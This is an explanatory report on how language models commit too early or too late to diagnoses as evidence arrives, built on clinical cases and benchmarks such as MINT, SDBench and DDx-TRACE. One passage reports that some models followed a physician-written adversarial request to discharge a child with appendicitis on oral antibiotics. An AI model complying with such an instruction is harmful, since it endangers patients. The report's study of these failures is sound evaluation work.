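# Premature commitment to a single hypothesis by language models during sequential evidence gathering

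## What it means to keep several hypotheses open

A language model often has to explain something while the evidence is still coming in. For example, a patient may describe symptoms over several messages, or a coding agent may choose log files to open one at a time to find out why a program crashed. Premature commitment means settling on one hypothesis before the evidence justifies it. Physicians have worried about making this error for decades, and research on language models has borrowed much of their vocabulary.

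Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, discussed a healthy 44-year-old man who came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. His neurological examination was normal, but scans showed masses in his brain, which suggested cancer or an infection. A biopsy instead suggested vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels), and his doctors provisionally diagnosed it after consulting three specialties. They gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system. He felt better and went home.

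Over the next month he stayed well, but new scans showed the masses growing. Because he felt well, the doctors tapered the steroids. Another scan showed more growth. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and understand speech, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor.

Newman-Toker did not fault the doctors for choosing vasculitis as a working diagnosis. It explained all the recent symptoms, and starting treatment was reasonable too. The problem was that the clinicians later came to treat the provisional diagnosis as certain, both in the chart and in their own thinking, and did not reconsider it when scans counted against vasculitis. They also seem to have read too much into the patient's improvement. Steroids reduce the swelling around brain tumors, so he might well have felt better whether he had vasculitis or a tumor.

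### Four failures and their opposite

These doctors ordered scans, took tissue samples and called in specialists before settling on a diagnosis, and they still treated the wrong disease for months. The term "premature commitment" covers several failures, and any one of them can occur without the others.

*Early answering* is giving an answer while decisive evidence is still to come, whether or not a revision follows. *Lock-in* is failing to give up a hypothesis when later evidence counts against it. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 1,035 written medical cases into pieces and showed them to models turn by turn. At each turn the model could wait, answer, or change an earlier answer. In one case Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong diagnosis on turn 3, kept it on turn 4 and moved to the right one by turn 5. It answered too early but was not locked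 in, whereas the vasculitis team was locked in without having answered too early.

Lock-in is also different from forgetting, a distinction that *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws for conversations with chatbots. A model that forgets no longer has the relevant evidence in the text it is working from, while a locked-in model has the evidence and may even acknowledge it, but the old hypothesis still shapes what it writes.

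A *narrow hypothesis list* leaves out plausible explanations, so later evidence cannot favor them. In medicine, the list of hypotheses is called the differential diagnosis. It contains the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, ideally with a probability for each. *A Case Report of Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia Presenting as Bilateral Knee Pain* (Rosselli, Sanoja and Apicella, 2026) describes a 34-year-old runner and construction worker who went to an emergency department three times with sore knees. On the first two visits, physicians attributed the pain to his muscles and joints, as one would expect in a runner. On the third, they drew blood and found a white cell count of 395,000, against a normal upper limit of about 11,000. If leukemia was not on the list during the earlier visits, the physicians had no reason to order the test that found it.

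*Confirming search* is choosing questions or tests that fit the leading hypothesis rather than ones that could distinguish it from its rivals. The steroid treatment was an accidental test of this kind. A good response fitted a tumor about as well as it fitted vasculitis, so the doctors could not tell from it which of the two they were treating.

The opposite error is *over-switching*: dropping a well-supported hypothesis because of weak evidence or pressure. It matters for any attempt to fix premature commitment, because a model that abandons its view whenever someone objects will never appear to have committed too early. Fang and colleagues cite work in which models in clinical conversations gave up correct early assessments in favor of later suggestions.

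Three terms from the clinical literature recur in research on models. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it sufficiently. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information received. Awanzo and Thompson's review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) gives the example of a clinician who mistakes a torn aorta for a heart attack and then cannot use the findings that conflict with that diagnosis. Diagnostic momentum means that a diagnosis comes to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next, without new evidence. Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* describes how this happens in electronic records, where a diagnosis first listed as probable spreads from note to note until it looks established.

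These terms overlap. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, for instance, describes premature closure as a result of misplaced early confidence, not as a bias in its own right. The term also has a broader meaning when applied to machines. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define it as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". One of their measures is how often a model picks an option on a multiple-choice question after they have removed the correct one. This measures readiness to answer, which is related to early answering, but it cannot show whether the model would have changed its answer, because the model receives no further evidence.

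### Updating three hypotheses

To call any of this an error, one needs to know what the evidence did justify. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives the correct change in a probability when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and a finding E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the finding. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the finding if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the finding, added up across all the hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next finding.

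Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, A, B or C, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two tests come back positive, and their results are independent given the disease.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of first finding | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after first finding | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of second finding | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
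| Probability after both findings | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Same, if C was dropped at the start | 0.40 | 0.60 | none |

For the first finding, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives the third row. The second finding works the same way. The most probable disease changes from A to B to C, although neither finding is dramatic and no disease's probability comes close to zero. Even after both findings, the probability of C is below 0.5.

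An agent that names A at the start and C at the end has answered early but updated properly, while one that still names A at the end is locked in. Suppose instead that the first finding had a likelihood of 0.4 under A and 0.5 under B. A, which began twice as likely as B, would still be 1.6 times as likely afterward, so an agent that switched from A to B would be over-switching.

In the last row of the table, the agent drops C at the start, so it begins with probabilities of two-thirds for A and one-third for B, and ends with 0.4 and 0.6. It can never conclude that C is true, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. It is also overconfident in B, giving it a probability of 0.6 when the correct figure is 0.33.

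Shortening the list also does less obvious harm. The second finding is equally likely under A and B, so it leaves this agent's probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6, where they stood after the first finding. With only A and B on the list, the second test is a waste of money, and an agent that chooses its tests sensibly will not order it. An outside observer might call this confirming search, but the choice of test was sound given the list, and the mistake was shortening the list earlier.

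If none of the hypotheses under consideration consistently predicts the findings, the list is probably missing one. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested whether language models recognize this. With small exceptions, a record of failed predictions did not affect whether they widened the set of hypotheses, though they did respond when told explicitly how much they would gain by widening it. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system that manages hypotheses from outside the model. It keeps a small pool of competing hypotheses, reweighs and revises them as evidence arrives, and picks the questions that best distinguish between them.

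Lin and colleagues describe lock-in in the same Bayesian terms, as "early posterior collapse". By this they mean that the model behaves as if one interpretation had all the probability before anything has ruled out the others. They infer the collapse from traces of the old interpretation in the final output and do not observe a probability inside the model.

### When stopping is right

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis at each point, but it doesn't determine when to stop collecting evidence. Deciding when to stop also requires weighing the burden of further tests against the harm of a mistake.

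In the same three-disease example, if every wrong diagnosis is equally bad, an agent that stops at once should name A, and it will be right 60% of the time. If it runs the first test instead, the result is positive with probability 0.38, which makes B the best choice, and negative with probability 0.62, which leaves A as the best choice. The agent is then right if the test is positive and the disease is B, which has probability 0.18, or if the test is negative and the disease is A, which has probability 0.48. These add up to 0.66, so testing and then choosing is right 66% of the time.

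The test therefore reduces the probability of error by 0.06, so it is worth running if it costs less than 0.06 times the loss from a wrong diagnosis. If a wrong diagnosis costs the equivalent of $10,000, the agent should pay up to $600 for the test. If the test costs $700 and no other test can follow, the agent does better to name A immediately, even though it will be wrong four times in ten. Committing early is an error only if, by a standard like this one, gathering more evidence was worthwhile.

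A test can raise or lower the agent's confidence in A, but the expected change is zero. A positive result lowers the probability of A to 0.32 and a negative one raises it to 0.77, and the average of the two, weighted by how often each happens, is exactly the original 0.6. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works through this property for agents that must decide when to pass a problem on. Waiting for the result can still improve the decision, because the agent chooses after seeing it.

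A test is useless if every possible result would lead to the same choice. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's threshold model is a long-standing version of this idea in medicine. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarizes it, a doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without testing when it is above a second, higher threshold, and investigate further when it is in between. These thresholds depend on the stakes. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the same evidence can justify treating one patient and waiting with another.

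The value of the second test in the example depends on what the agent already knows. At the start the test has no value, because A remains the best choice whatever the result. It also has no value after a negative first test. After a positive first test, it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 47% to 52%, because a positive result now makes C the most likely diagnosis. An agent that looks only one step ahead would dismiss the second test at the start and miss that the first test can make it useful. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* makes the general point that such short-sighted rules ignore the value of being able to continue. The full calculation compares stopping now with spending resources on one more observation and then deciding as well as possible, and repeats the comparison at every step.

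Agents often test hypotheses by asking a person questions, which uses up that person's patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) decide whether to ask a clarifying question by weighing the expected gain from the answer against the effort it demands of the user.

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes two simulated tasks that show why counting tests is no substitute for the calculation. In one, a model had to pick the best of 14 candidates and pay for each inspection. The original model and a version with extra training both found the same leader after a few inspections. The original inspected all 14, paid 134 and finished with a net value of −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight, paid 27, picked the same candidate and finished with 66.29. In the other task, stocking a shop, the more thorough model did better. The original model noticed that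 one item would be valuable later, but it began stocking the shelf on incomplete information and had no money left for that item. The trained version examined all eight items before planning and got full marks.

A model that gathers evidence for too long can also be pushed into stopping too early. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found tool-using agents that kept querying sources they had judged useless. Telling one of them, Qwen3-8B, that it could also answer from its own knowledge made it stop sooner, but when it stopped did not depend on the evidence. On questions where the source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

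### How an agent gathers evidence

In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses a question, a search or a tool call, reads the result and chooses again until it gives an answer or runs out of steps.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical version built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient. On each turn it may ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the agent asks for it specifically. The case ends when the agent commits to a diagnosis, which is scored for accuracy, and the cost of the tests is added up.

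This design and the one by Fang and colleagues reveal different failures. In the Gatekeeper setup, the agent finds only what it looks for, so a narrow list of hypotheses or a search for confirming evidence can make it miss important findings. But the agent commits to a diagnosis only once, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't show whether it would have revised its answer after more evidence. Fang and colleagues let models revise any number of times, but they supply all the evidence on a fixed schedule, so their test doesn't measure how a model searches.

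Unlike a human diagnostician, a language model does not normally carry a private running belief from turn to turn. At each turn, the surrounding program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model continues it. That text includes the patient's answers, the test results, and whatever the model itself wrote earlier. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the history that a model conditions on likewise contains both the user's turns and the assistant's.

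Suppose the model wrote "this is probably vasculitis" on turn 2. On turn 3, its context contains both that sentence and the biopsy report. By Bayes' rule, the sentence should not change the probability of vasculitis, because it was based on findings the model has already taken into account. Whether models do discount their own earlier text is an empirical question, and the answer is relevant to how lock-in arises.

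In long conversations, some programs replace older turns with a summary to save space. Lin and colleagues point out that a summary can keep the facts but omit how certain they were, so that two interpretations that were both still possible become one. The man's medical chart had a similar problem, since it kept "vasculitis" but dropped "provisional".

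## Answering before the evidence is complete

MINT, a turn-by-turn benchmark built by Fang and colleagues, records when a model first names a diagnosis. Its 1,035 multiple-choice cases come from five sets of medical questions, with 600 from MedQA, which is based on US medical licensing exams. A language model, Qwen3-32B, split each case into pieces that each held one kind of information, such as the patient's age, the physical examination or a laboratory result. The median case had nine turns. Models were almost as accurate when shown all the pieces at once as when shown the original text (less than one percentage point lower on average), so the splitting itself lost little information.

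Eleven models worked through the cases in two conditions. In the question-first condition, a model saw the question and answer options before any clinical facts and was told to wait whenever the information was insufficient. In the question-last condition, the model saw the same facts in the same order but got the question only at the end, so it could not answer early.

Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, picked an option in 99.9% of cases before it received anything beyond the question and the options. GPT-5-mini did this in 5.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7%.

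Fang and colleagues also report that models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns. That figure accompanies a plot for GPT-5-mini alone, in conversations of 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns, so it is not an average over the eleven models. In nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 6.5 and MedGemma-27B, another medical model, at turn 7.2. About 18.5% of the very early answers were wrong, close to the 19.6% error rate for GPT-5-mini's first answers in nine-turn cases. The model may have answered early mainly when the first few facts were enough to identify the diagnosis.

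### What a wrong first answer shows

The table gives results, in percent, for six of the models on MedQA. The accuracy figures exclude cases in which the model never answered.

| Model | Everything at once | First answer | Last answer | Question last | Never answered (question first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 21.7 |
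| Med42-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.3 | 73.1 | 76.4 | 75.6 | 50.3 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.3 | 36.2 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 27.2 |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers when it had all the evidence. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect Bayesian reasoner would be less accurate after three findings than after ten.

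MINT's instructions also include no penalty for revising an early answer, and they don't define "insufficient". A model that is 75% sure might reasonably offer a provisional diagnosis if it can revise it later.

GPT-5-mini corrected about 85% of its initial mistakes. Between its first and last answers, it went from wrong to right in 20.0% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%, which raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 94.8%. It answered early without locking in to its first answers, and hiding the question until the end improved its final accuracy by only 0.2 points.

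Fang and colleagues recommend asking the diagnostic question late, which they say improves accuracy at the first answer by up to 62.6 points. The figure matches Med42-70B's results on 99 dermatology cases, where the accuracy of its first answer was 29.3% with the question first and 91.9% with the question last. But when the question comes first, Med42-70B almost always answers before it has any facts about the patient, so the comparison is between a blind guess and an informed diagnosis. By its last answer in the question-first condition, the model had reached 89.9%, so asking late improved the accuracy of the final diagnosis by two points.

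On MedQA the same model gained more from the delay, scoring 79.0% with it and 68.3% without it, and for some smaller models answering early lowered final accuracy. MedGemma-1.5-4B usually answered on the first turn, changed its answer in only 8.4% of cases, and finished at 32.4%, although it reached 57.0% on the same evidence when the question came last. This looks like lock-in, but the instructions told a model that chose "wait" after answering to repeat its previous answer, so a small model that kept returning "wait" regardless of the evidence would produce the same record.

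Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 29.8% as the evidence came in. The model changed its answer in 52.2% of cases, so it was not stuck on one answer, but it went from right to wrong more often (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%). Some of this may be over-switching, and some may be difficulty with the task, since the model scored only 53.3% when given all the evidence at once. It scored 50.2% when the question came last, so it could use evidence spread over many turns. It did much worse when it had to decide at each turn whether to answer.

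Fang and colleagues summarize revision by dividing the number of answers changed from wrong to right by the number changed from right to wrong, and report ratios of up to 10.6 for commercial models. The ratio is unstable when right-to-wrong changes are rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from right to wrong in 0.6% of the MedQA cases it answered, or about three cases, so one more or one fewer would change its ratio a lot.

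In MINT a model can always revise its answer, but in many settings the first answer is final. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examines diagnosis tasks of this kind. Each case is labeled with the earliest turn at which the evidence is enough to pick the right diagnosis out of ten. Some models submitted a wrong diagnosis before that turn. When the researchers then supplied the evidence up to the labeled turn, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. Waiting could therefore have prevented many of these mistakes. In the remaining cases, the models still ranked another disease first despite having sufficient evidence.

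### Cases a model never answers

The final accuracies in the table are shares of the cases each model answered, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's 93.2% accuracy excludes the 21.7% of cases it never answered. Across all MedQA cases, it finished with the right answer in about 73% (0.783 × 93.2%), compared with 89% when the question came last. MedGemma-27B shows a bigger gap, 38% against 75%, because it left half of the cases unanswered. For GPT-5-mini, counting all cases changes the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

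The two models that look most patient in MINT made the opposite mistake of waiting too long. In a fifth of the cases, Claude was still waiting at the final turn, when it had seen all the evidence, although it is right 94.1% of the time when it gets everything at once. The standing instructions don't specify how many pieces of evidence to expect, so it may have been waiting for more.

Abstentions also make models hard to compare, because a model's measured accuracy rises if it leaves the difficult cases unanswered. Fang and colleagues observe that models that answered later lost less accuracy at their first answer. In nine-turn cases, the loss was 6.4 points for Claude and 50.0 points for Med42-70B. Part of that difference comes from answering with more evidence, and part may come from Claude skipping 22% of the cases.

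### Moving the laboratory results

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues put the laboratory results at turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases without changing the findings. When the results came at turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that same turn in 75.0% of cases. The share was 13.9% when they came at turn 5 and 8.3% at turn 10. For diseases that doctors diagnose largely from lab tests, such as infections and hormone disorders, the turn-2 figure was 88.0%, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

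Fang and colleagues call lab results a "lure", but their comparison across turns probably exaggerates how strongly lab results prompt a first answer. A model can give a first answer only once, and GPT-5-mini had usually done so by turn 5, and certainly by turn 10, which left few cases in which lab results could prompt one. Comparing cases with lab results at turn 2 to cases with some other finding at that turn would be more informative. The sample also seems small, since all of these percentages fit counts out of 36 cases, 25 of them involving lab-dependent diseases.

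Lab results are often the most informative part of a case, and a good reasoner should be readier to answer after an informative finding, so the word "lure" may also wrongly imply that answering was a mistake. Across the 249 MedQA cases with lab results, GPT-5-mini answered sooner when the results came early and was about as accurate. Its first answers were right 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst when the results came last, at 69.1%, compared with 71.5% when they came early.

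The paper also recommends saving lab results for later turns to prevent an accuracy drop of up to 23.3 points. That figure measures the effect of moving the question, not the lab results. With the lab results at the end in both cases, Claude scored 92.4% when the question came last and 69.1% on first answers when the question came first. Moving the lab results from early to late did have larger effects in individual specialties. GPT-5-mini's first-answer accuracy rose from 54.5% to 90.9% in dermatology and fell from 65.2% to 47.8% in obstetrics and gynecology, but these groups seem to contain only 11 and 23 cases.

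### Answering when no answer is right

For their test with the correct option removed, Handler and colleagues used questions from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a collection from African medical schools, and left half of the questions intact. The instructions allowed models to abstain. On the altered questions, five models nevertheless picked one of the remaining options between 53% and 82% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this least and Claude Opus 4.7 most. (A more cautious prompt lowered the rates without eliminating the problem.)

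Handler and colleagues also gave the models 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Some of these conversations leave out information a doctor would want. The models answered such cases without asking for clarification 73% to 96% of the time when the case seemed low-risk, compared with 5% to 36% when it might be urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but overlook missing context when a case seems harmless.

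That may be true, but the two rates count different failures. A model fails a low-risk case by not asking for clarification, and an urgent case by not directing the patient to prompt care. A model that told everyone with chest pain to go to hospital would pass the urgent cases without detecting that information was missing. The prompt also asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage a model to reply with a question.

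Handler and colleagues' measure of premature closure can include responses that keep several hypotheses open. In one of their examples, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave little context. Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. They present this as premature closure because the model gave specific guidance without enough context. In this report's terms, Grok 3 gave advice too early but did not commit to any diagnosis.

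Another example comes from a set of 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The user describes a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asks for discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. The evidence was adequate and the diagnosis was right, but the models failed by following a dangerous instruction.

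The ranking of models also depends on the question format. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the multiple-choice questions and the best on the hostile questions, though it still failed 59% of the latter. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on multiple choice and the second worst on HealthBench. If a single tendency to commit too early caused all these results, the rankings should agree more closely.

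These tests measure only whether a model will answer on incomplete evidence, because no new evidence follows its reply. A model that fails every item could update perfectly on later results, and one that always abstains correctly could still keep its first diagnosis after new results contradict it.

### When models stop asking

In MINT, the model receives evidence whatever it does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, instead made models ask for evidence and determined exactly when each model had enough evidence to answer. Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

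In a simplified version of one logic puzzle, Alice is smart, and the task is to determine whether she is pleasant. Everyone smart is jittery, everyone both jittery and worried is pleasant, and everyone pleasant is worried. Asking whether Alice is worried settles the answer, because she is pleasant if she is worried and not pleasant if she isn't. Harder puzzles need more facts. Huang and colleagues define k as the size of the smallest set of missing facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. They then check for final sufficiency, which means that the model gathered enough facts to leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

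Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model answered too early, because models often guess correctly. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only the opening information from cases in MediQ, an interactive medical benchmark, without letting it ask questions. It chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the information. For the logic puzzles, they wrote two versions of each that start from identical facts but have opposite answers, so a model that stops too early can do no better than chance across the pair.

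The next table shows results for logic puzzles that need three facts. The last column gives the calculated accuracy for a model that is always right when it has enough facts and right half the time when it doesn't.

| Model | Average number of turns | Had enough facts (%) | Right answer (%) | Expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5 | 85.8 | 93.5 | 93 |
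| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 40.5 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 27.5 | 61.8 | 64 |

The last two columns nearly match, so the weaker models behaved much as if they were flipping coins in most of the puzzles. Their accuracy of 60% to 70% doesn't show how often they stopped without the facts they needed. This is firmer evidence of a mistake than MINT's first answers, because the models could ask questions without penalty, their answer was final, and the prompt warned in capitals that the initial facts were insufficient.

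Besides stopping early, Qwen3-30B often asked about the wrong things, since it took 3.7 turns on average for puzzles that three well-chosen questions would settle. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of early stopping by rejecting any answer that came before the third question. Final sufficiency, the share of puzzles a model ended with enough information, rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B, so it still lacked enough information in nearly half of them. For GPT-5-mini, which rarely stopped so soon, the rise was 2.9 points and not statistically significant. The rejection may also have helped by indicating that something was still missing.

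The better models made the opposite error. GPT-5 kept asking questions after it had enough facts in 81.5% of the three-fact puzzles. This is a sensible precaution in MT-InfoSeek, where extra questions carry no penalty. It would be wasteful if each question were a blood test, and some benchmarks in which models order tests do charge for them.

The same model can gather enough evidence in one domain and answer too soon in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had enough facts when it answered in just 38% of the three-fact logic puzzles, but in 95.5% of the three-fact puzzles about gene networks, where the task was to determine whether a particular gene ends up on or off. GPT-5 did best on the logic puzzles but often stopped too soon on the gene puzzles. In the three-fact gene puzzles, it asked 2.3 questions on average and had enough facts in 60% of cases.

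The medical problems follow decision trees from textbooks and clinical guidelines. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 35-year-old has pain in the upper limb. The model asks where it hurts most (the hand), whether the fingers change color in the cold (no) and whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends (yes), which points to trigger finger. In problems with four missing facts and no irrelevant questions to choose from, GPT-5 obtained 81% of the needed facts and chose the right recommendation 70% of the time. Qwen3-4B obtained 68% of the facts and chose correctly 34% of the time.

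A model in MT-InfoSeek commits once and then the problem ends, so these results say nothing about lock-in.

### Overconfidence or a policy of answering

A model can answer too early because it is overconfident, for example if it assigns 90% probability to a diagnosis when the evidence supports only 50%. It can also judge the odds correctly and answer anyway. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for premature closure in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, noting that a model may express low confidence and still answer "because its decision policy favors responsiveness".

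Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining to answer earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3, a model should answer only if p is above 75%. With c = 0, it should always answer, even if p is only 10%. Hu and colleagues note that models are usually scored in this second way, with no credit for expressing uncertainty, which rewards guessing. A model trained under that scoring could estimate probabilities very accurately and still answer far too early in a clinic, where mistakes can harm patients.

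The prompts for MINT and for Handler and colleagues' multiple-choice questions asked models for a confidence between 0 and 1, but neither paper's results relate those numbers to the decision to answer. Even if they had, the numbers might not have shown how sure the models were. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with whether they were right and with whether they chose to answer or abstain, and found that confidence followed the choice more closely. A high number may therefore reflect the decision to answer and reveal little about the grounds for it. Some models also barely vary the number. On one test, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses.

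Changing the penalty for errors is a better test. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does this for a fixed model to see whether the model changes when it answers or abstains. As the penalty rises, an overconfident model should still abstain more often, unless it is certain of everything, while a model with a fixed policy of answering should not change its behavior.

Without such a test, the existing results are only suggestive. Med42-70B's tendency to answer before reading anything about the patient looks like a policy or a failure to follow instructions. It later changed its answer in 58% of MedQA cases, so it cannot have been very strongly committed to those first answers.

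MT-InfoSeek points more toward mistaken beliefs about how much information is missing. When Huang and colleagues asked models how many facts a logic puzzle was missing, the models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact and 25.5% of those with three. In the logic puzzles, models whose initial reasoning named the particular facts they needed were more likely to end up with enough facts, but those whose reasoning included general remarks such as "need more information" were not.

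## Choosing tests and stopping in simulated diagnosis

In simulated diagnosis, unlike in MINT, the model chooses what evidence to gather by questioning a patient and ordering tests, and it decides when to stop. It can therefore fail by never ordering the decisive test or by answering before the result comes back.

### Paying for tests in SDBench

In Nori and colleagues' benchmark, SDBench, a Gatekeeper model reveals only what the agent asks for. The benchmark uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when an agent ordered a test that the published case didn't mention. That reply was a hint that the agent was on the wrong track, so Nori and colleagues had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possible problems and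 found none that leaked the diagnosis.

Each $300 visit covers all the questions the agent asks before it next orders tests. Tests cost extra, at a large US health system's 2023 list prices. OpenAI's o3 model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct because a diagnosis with that score would lead to much the same treatment as the true one. The baseline results date from 2025.

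| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |

o3 spent $5,105 more per case than GPT-4o and was right 29.3 percentage points more often, so each additional correct diagnosis cost about $17,400. If a misdiagnosis does more harm than that, which is likely for illnesses this serious, the extra spending was worthwhile. It doesn't follow that GPT-4o stopped too early, because o3 is also better at reasoning and might have won with the same test results.

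Nori and colleagues suspect that weaker models considered fewer diagnoses and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. If so, these models answered early because they had few hypotheses to test. The evidence is that accuracy and spending rose together across models, which fits this explanation but also fits others.

The physicians' 19.9% accuracy understates what doctors can do. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the journal picks cases that are hard enough to teach from. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred the physicians from search engines, because the published answers are online, which cut them off from references they would normally consult. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, but this probably didn't disadvantage them, since the models tended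 to do better on those cases than on the full set. No patient in SDBench is healthy, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent that orders many tests would diagnose a healthy patient with a disease.

An agent can spend a lot on tests and still search too narrowly. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by swallowing hand sanitizer. o3 fixated on antibiotic toxicity and ordered tests including a brain MRI and an EEG, which cannot show what a patient drank. It gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, a procedure in which a single model plays a panel of doctors, considered toxins within a hospital patient's reach from the first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a toxic alcohol panel supported this account, and the total cost was $795.

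Nori and colleagues found this case by reading examples in which o3 and MAI-DxO disagreed. They write that o3 "seemed to anchor on initial impressions" but don't report how often this happened. Because they read only disagreements, they left out the cases that both systems got right, so o3's mistakes are probably overrepresented. The example shows that anchoring can happen in SDBench, but not how much of o3's 21.4% error rate is due to anchoring.

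### Which scans a model asks for

SDBench scores only the final diagnosis, so its scores don't show what the model believed along the way. The benchmark *DDx-TRACE* (May 2026) makes models state their beliefs at every step. Its cases come from a teaching collection in neuroradiology, the use of scans to diagnose diseases of the brain and spine. The model starts with the patient's history but isn't told which scans are available. On each turn it either requests one scan in its own words or stops. After each request it lists four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1.

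Physicians labeled the scans in each case as essential, optional or unnecessary. Essential-evidence recall is the fraction of a case's essential scans that the model obtained. A diagnosis counts as *clinically supported* if, at some turn, the model has obtained every essential scan and its top diagnosis earns at least two-thirds of the available marks. The table shows results for six of the 13 models on 191 cases. The diagnosis score runs from 0 to 1 and allows partial credit.

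| Model | Scans requested | Essential scans obtained | Final diagnosis score | Clinically supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 76.7% | 0.54 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 72.2% | 0.55 | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 | 71.4% | 0.42 | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 71.6% | 0.43 | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.5 | 42.5% | 0.35 | 3.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7 | 57.9% | 0.17 | 2.6% |

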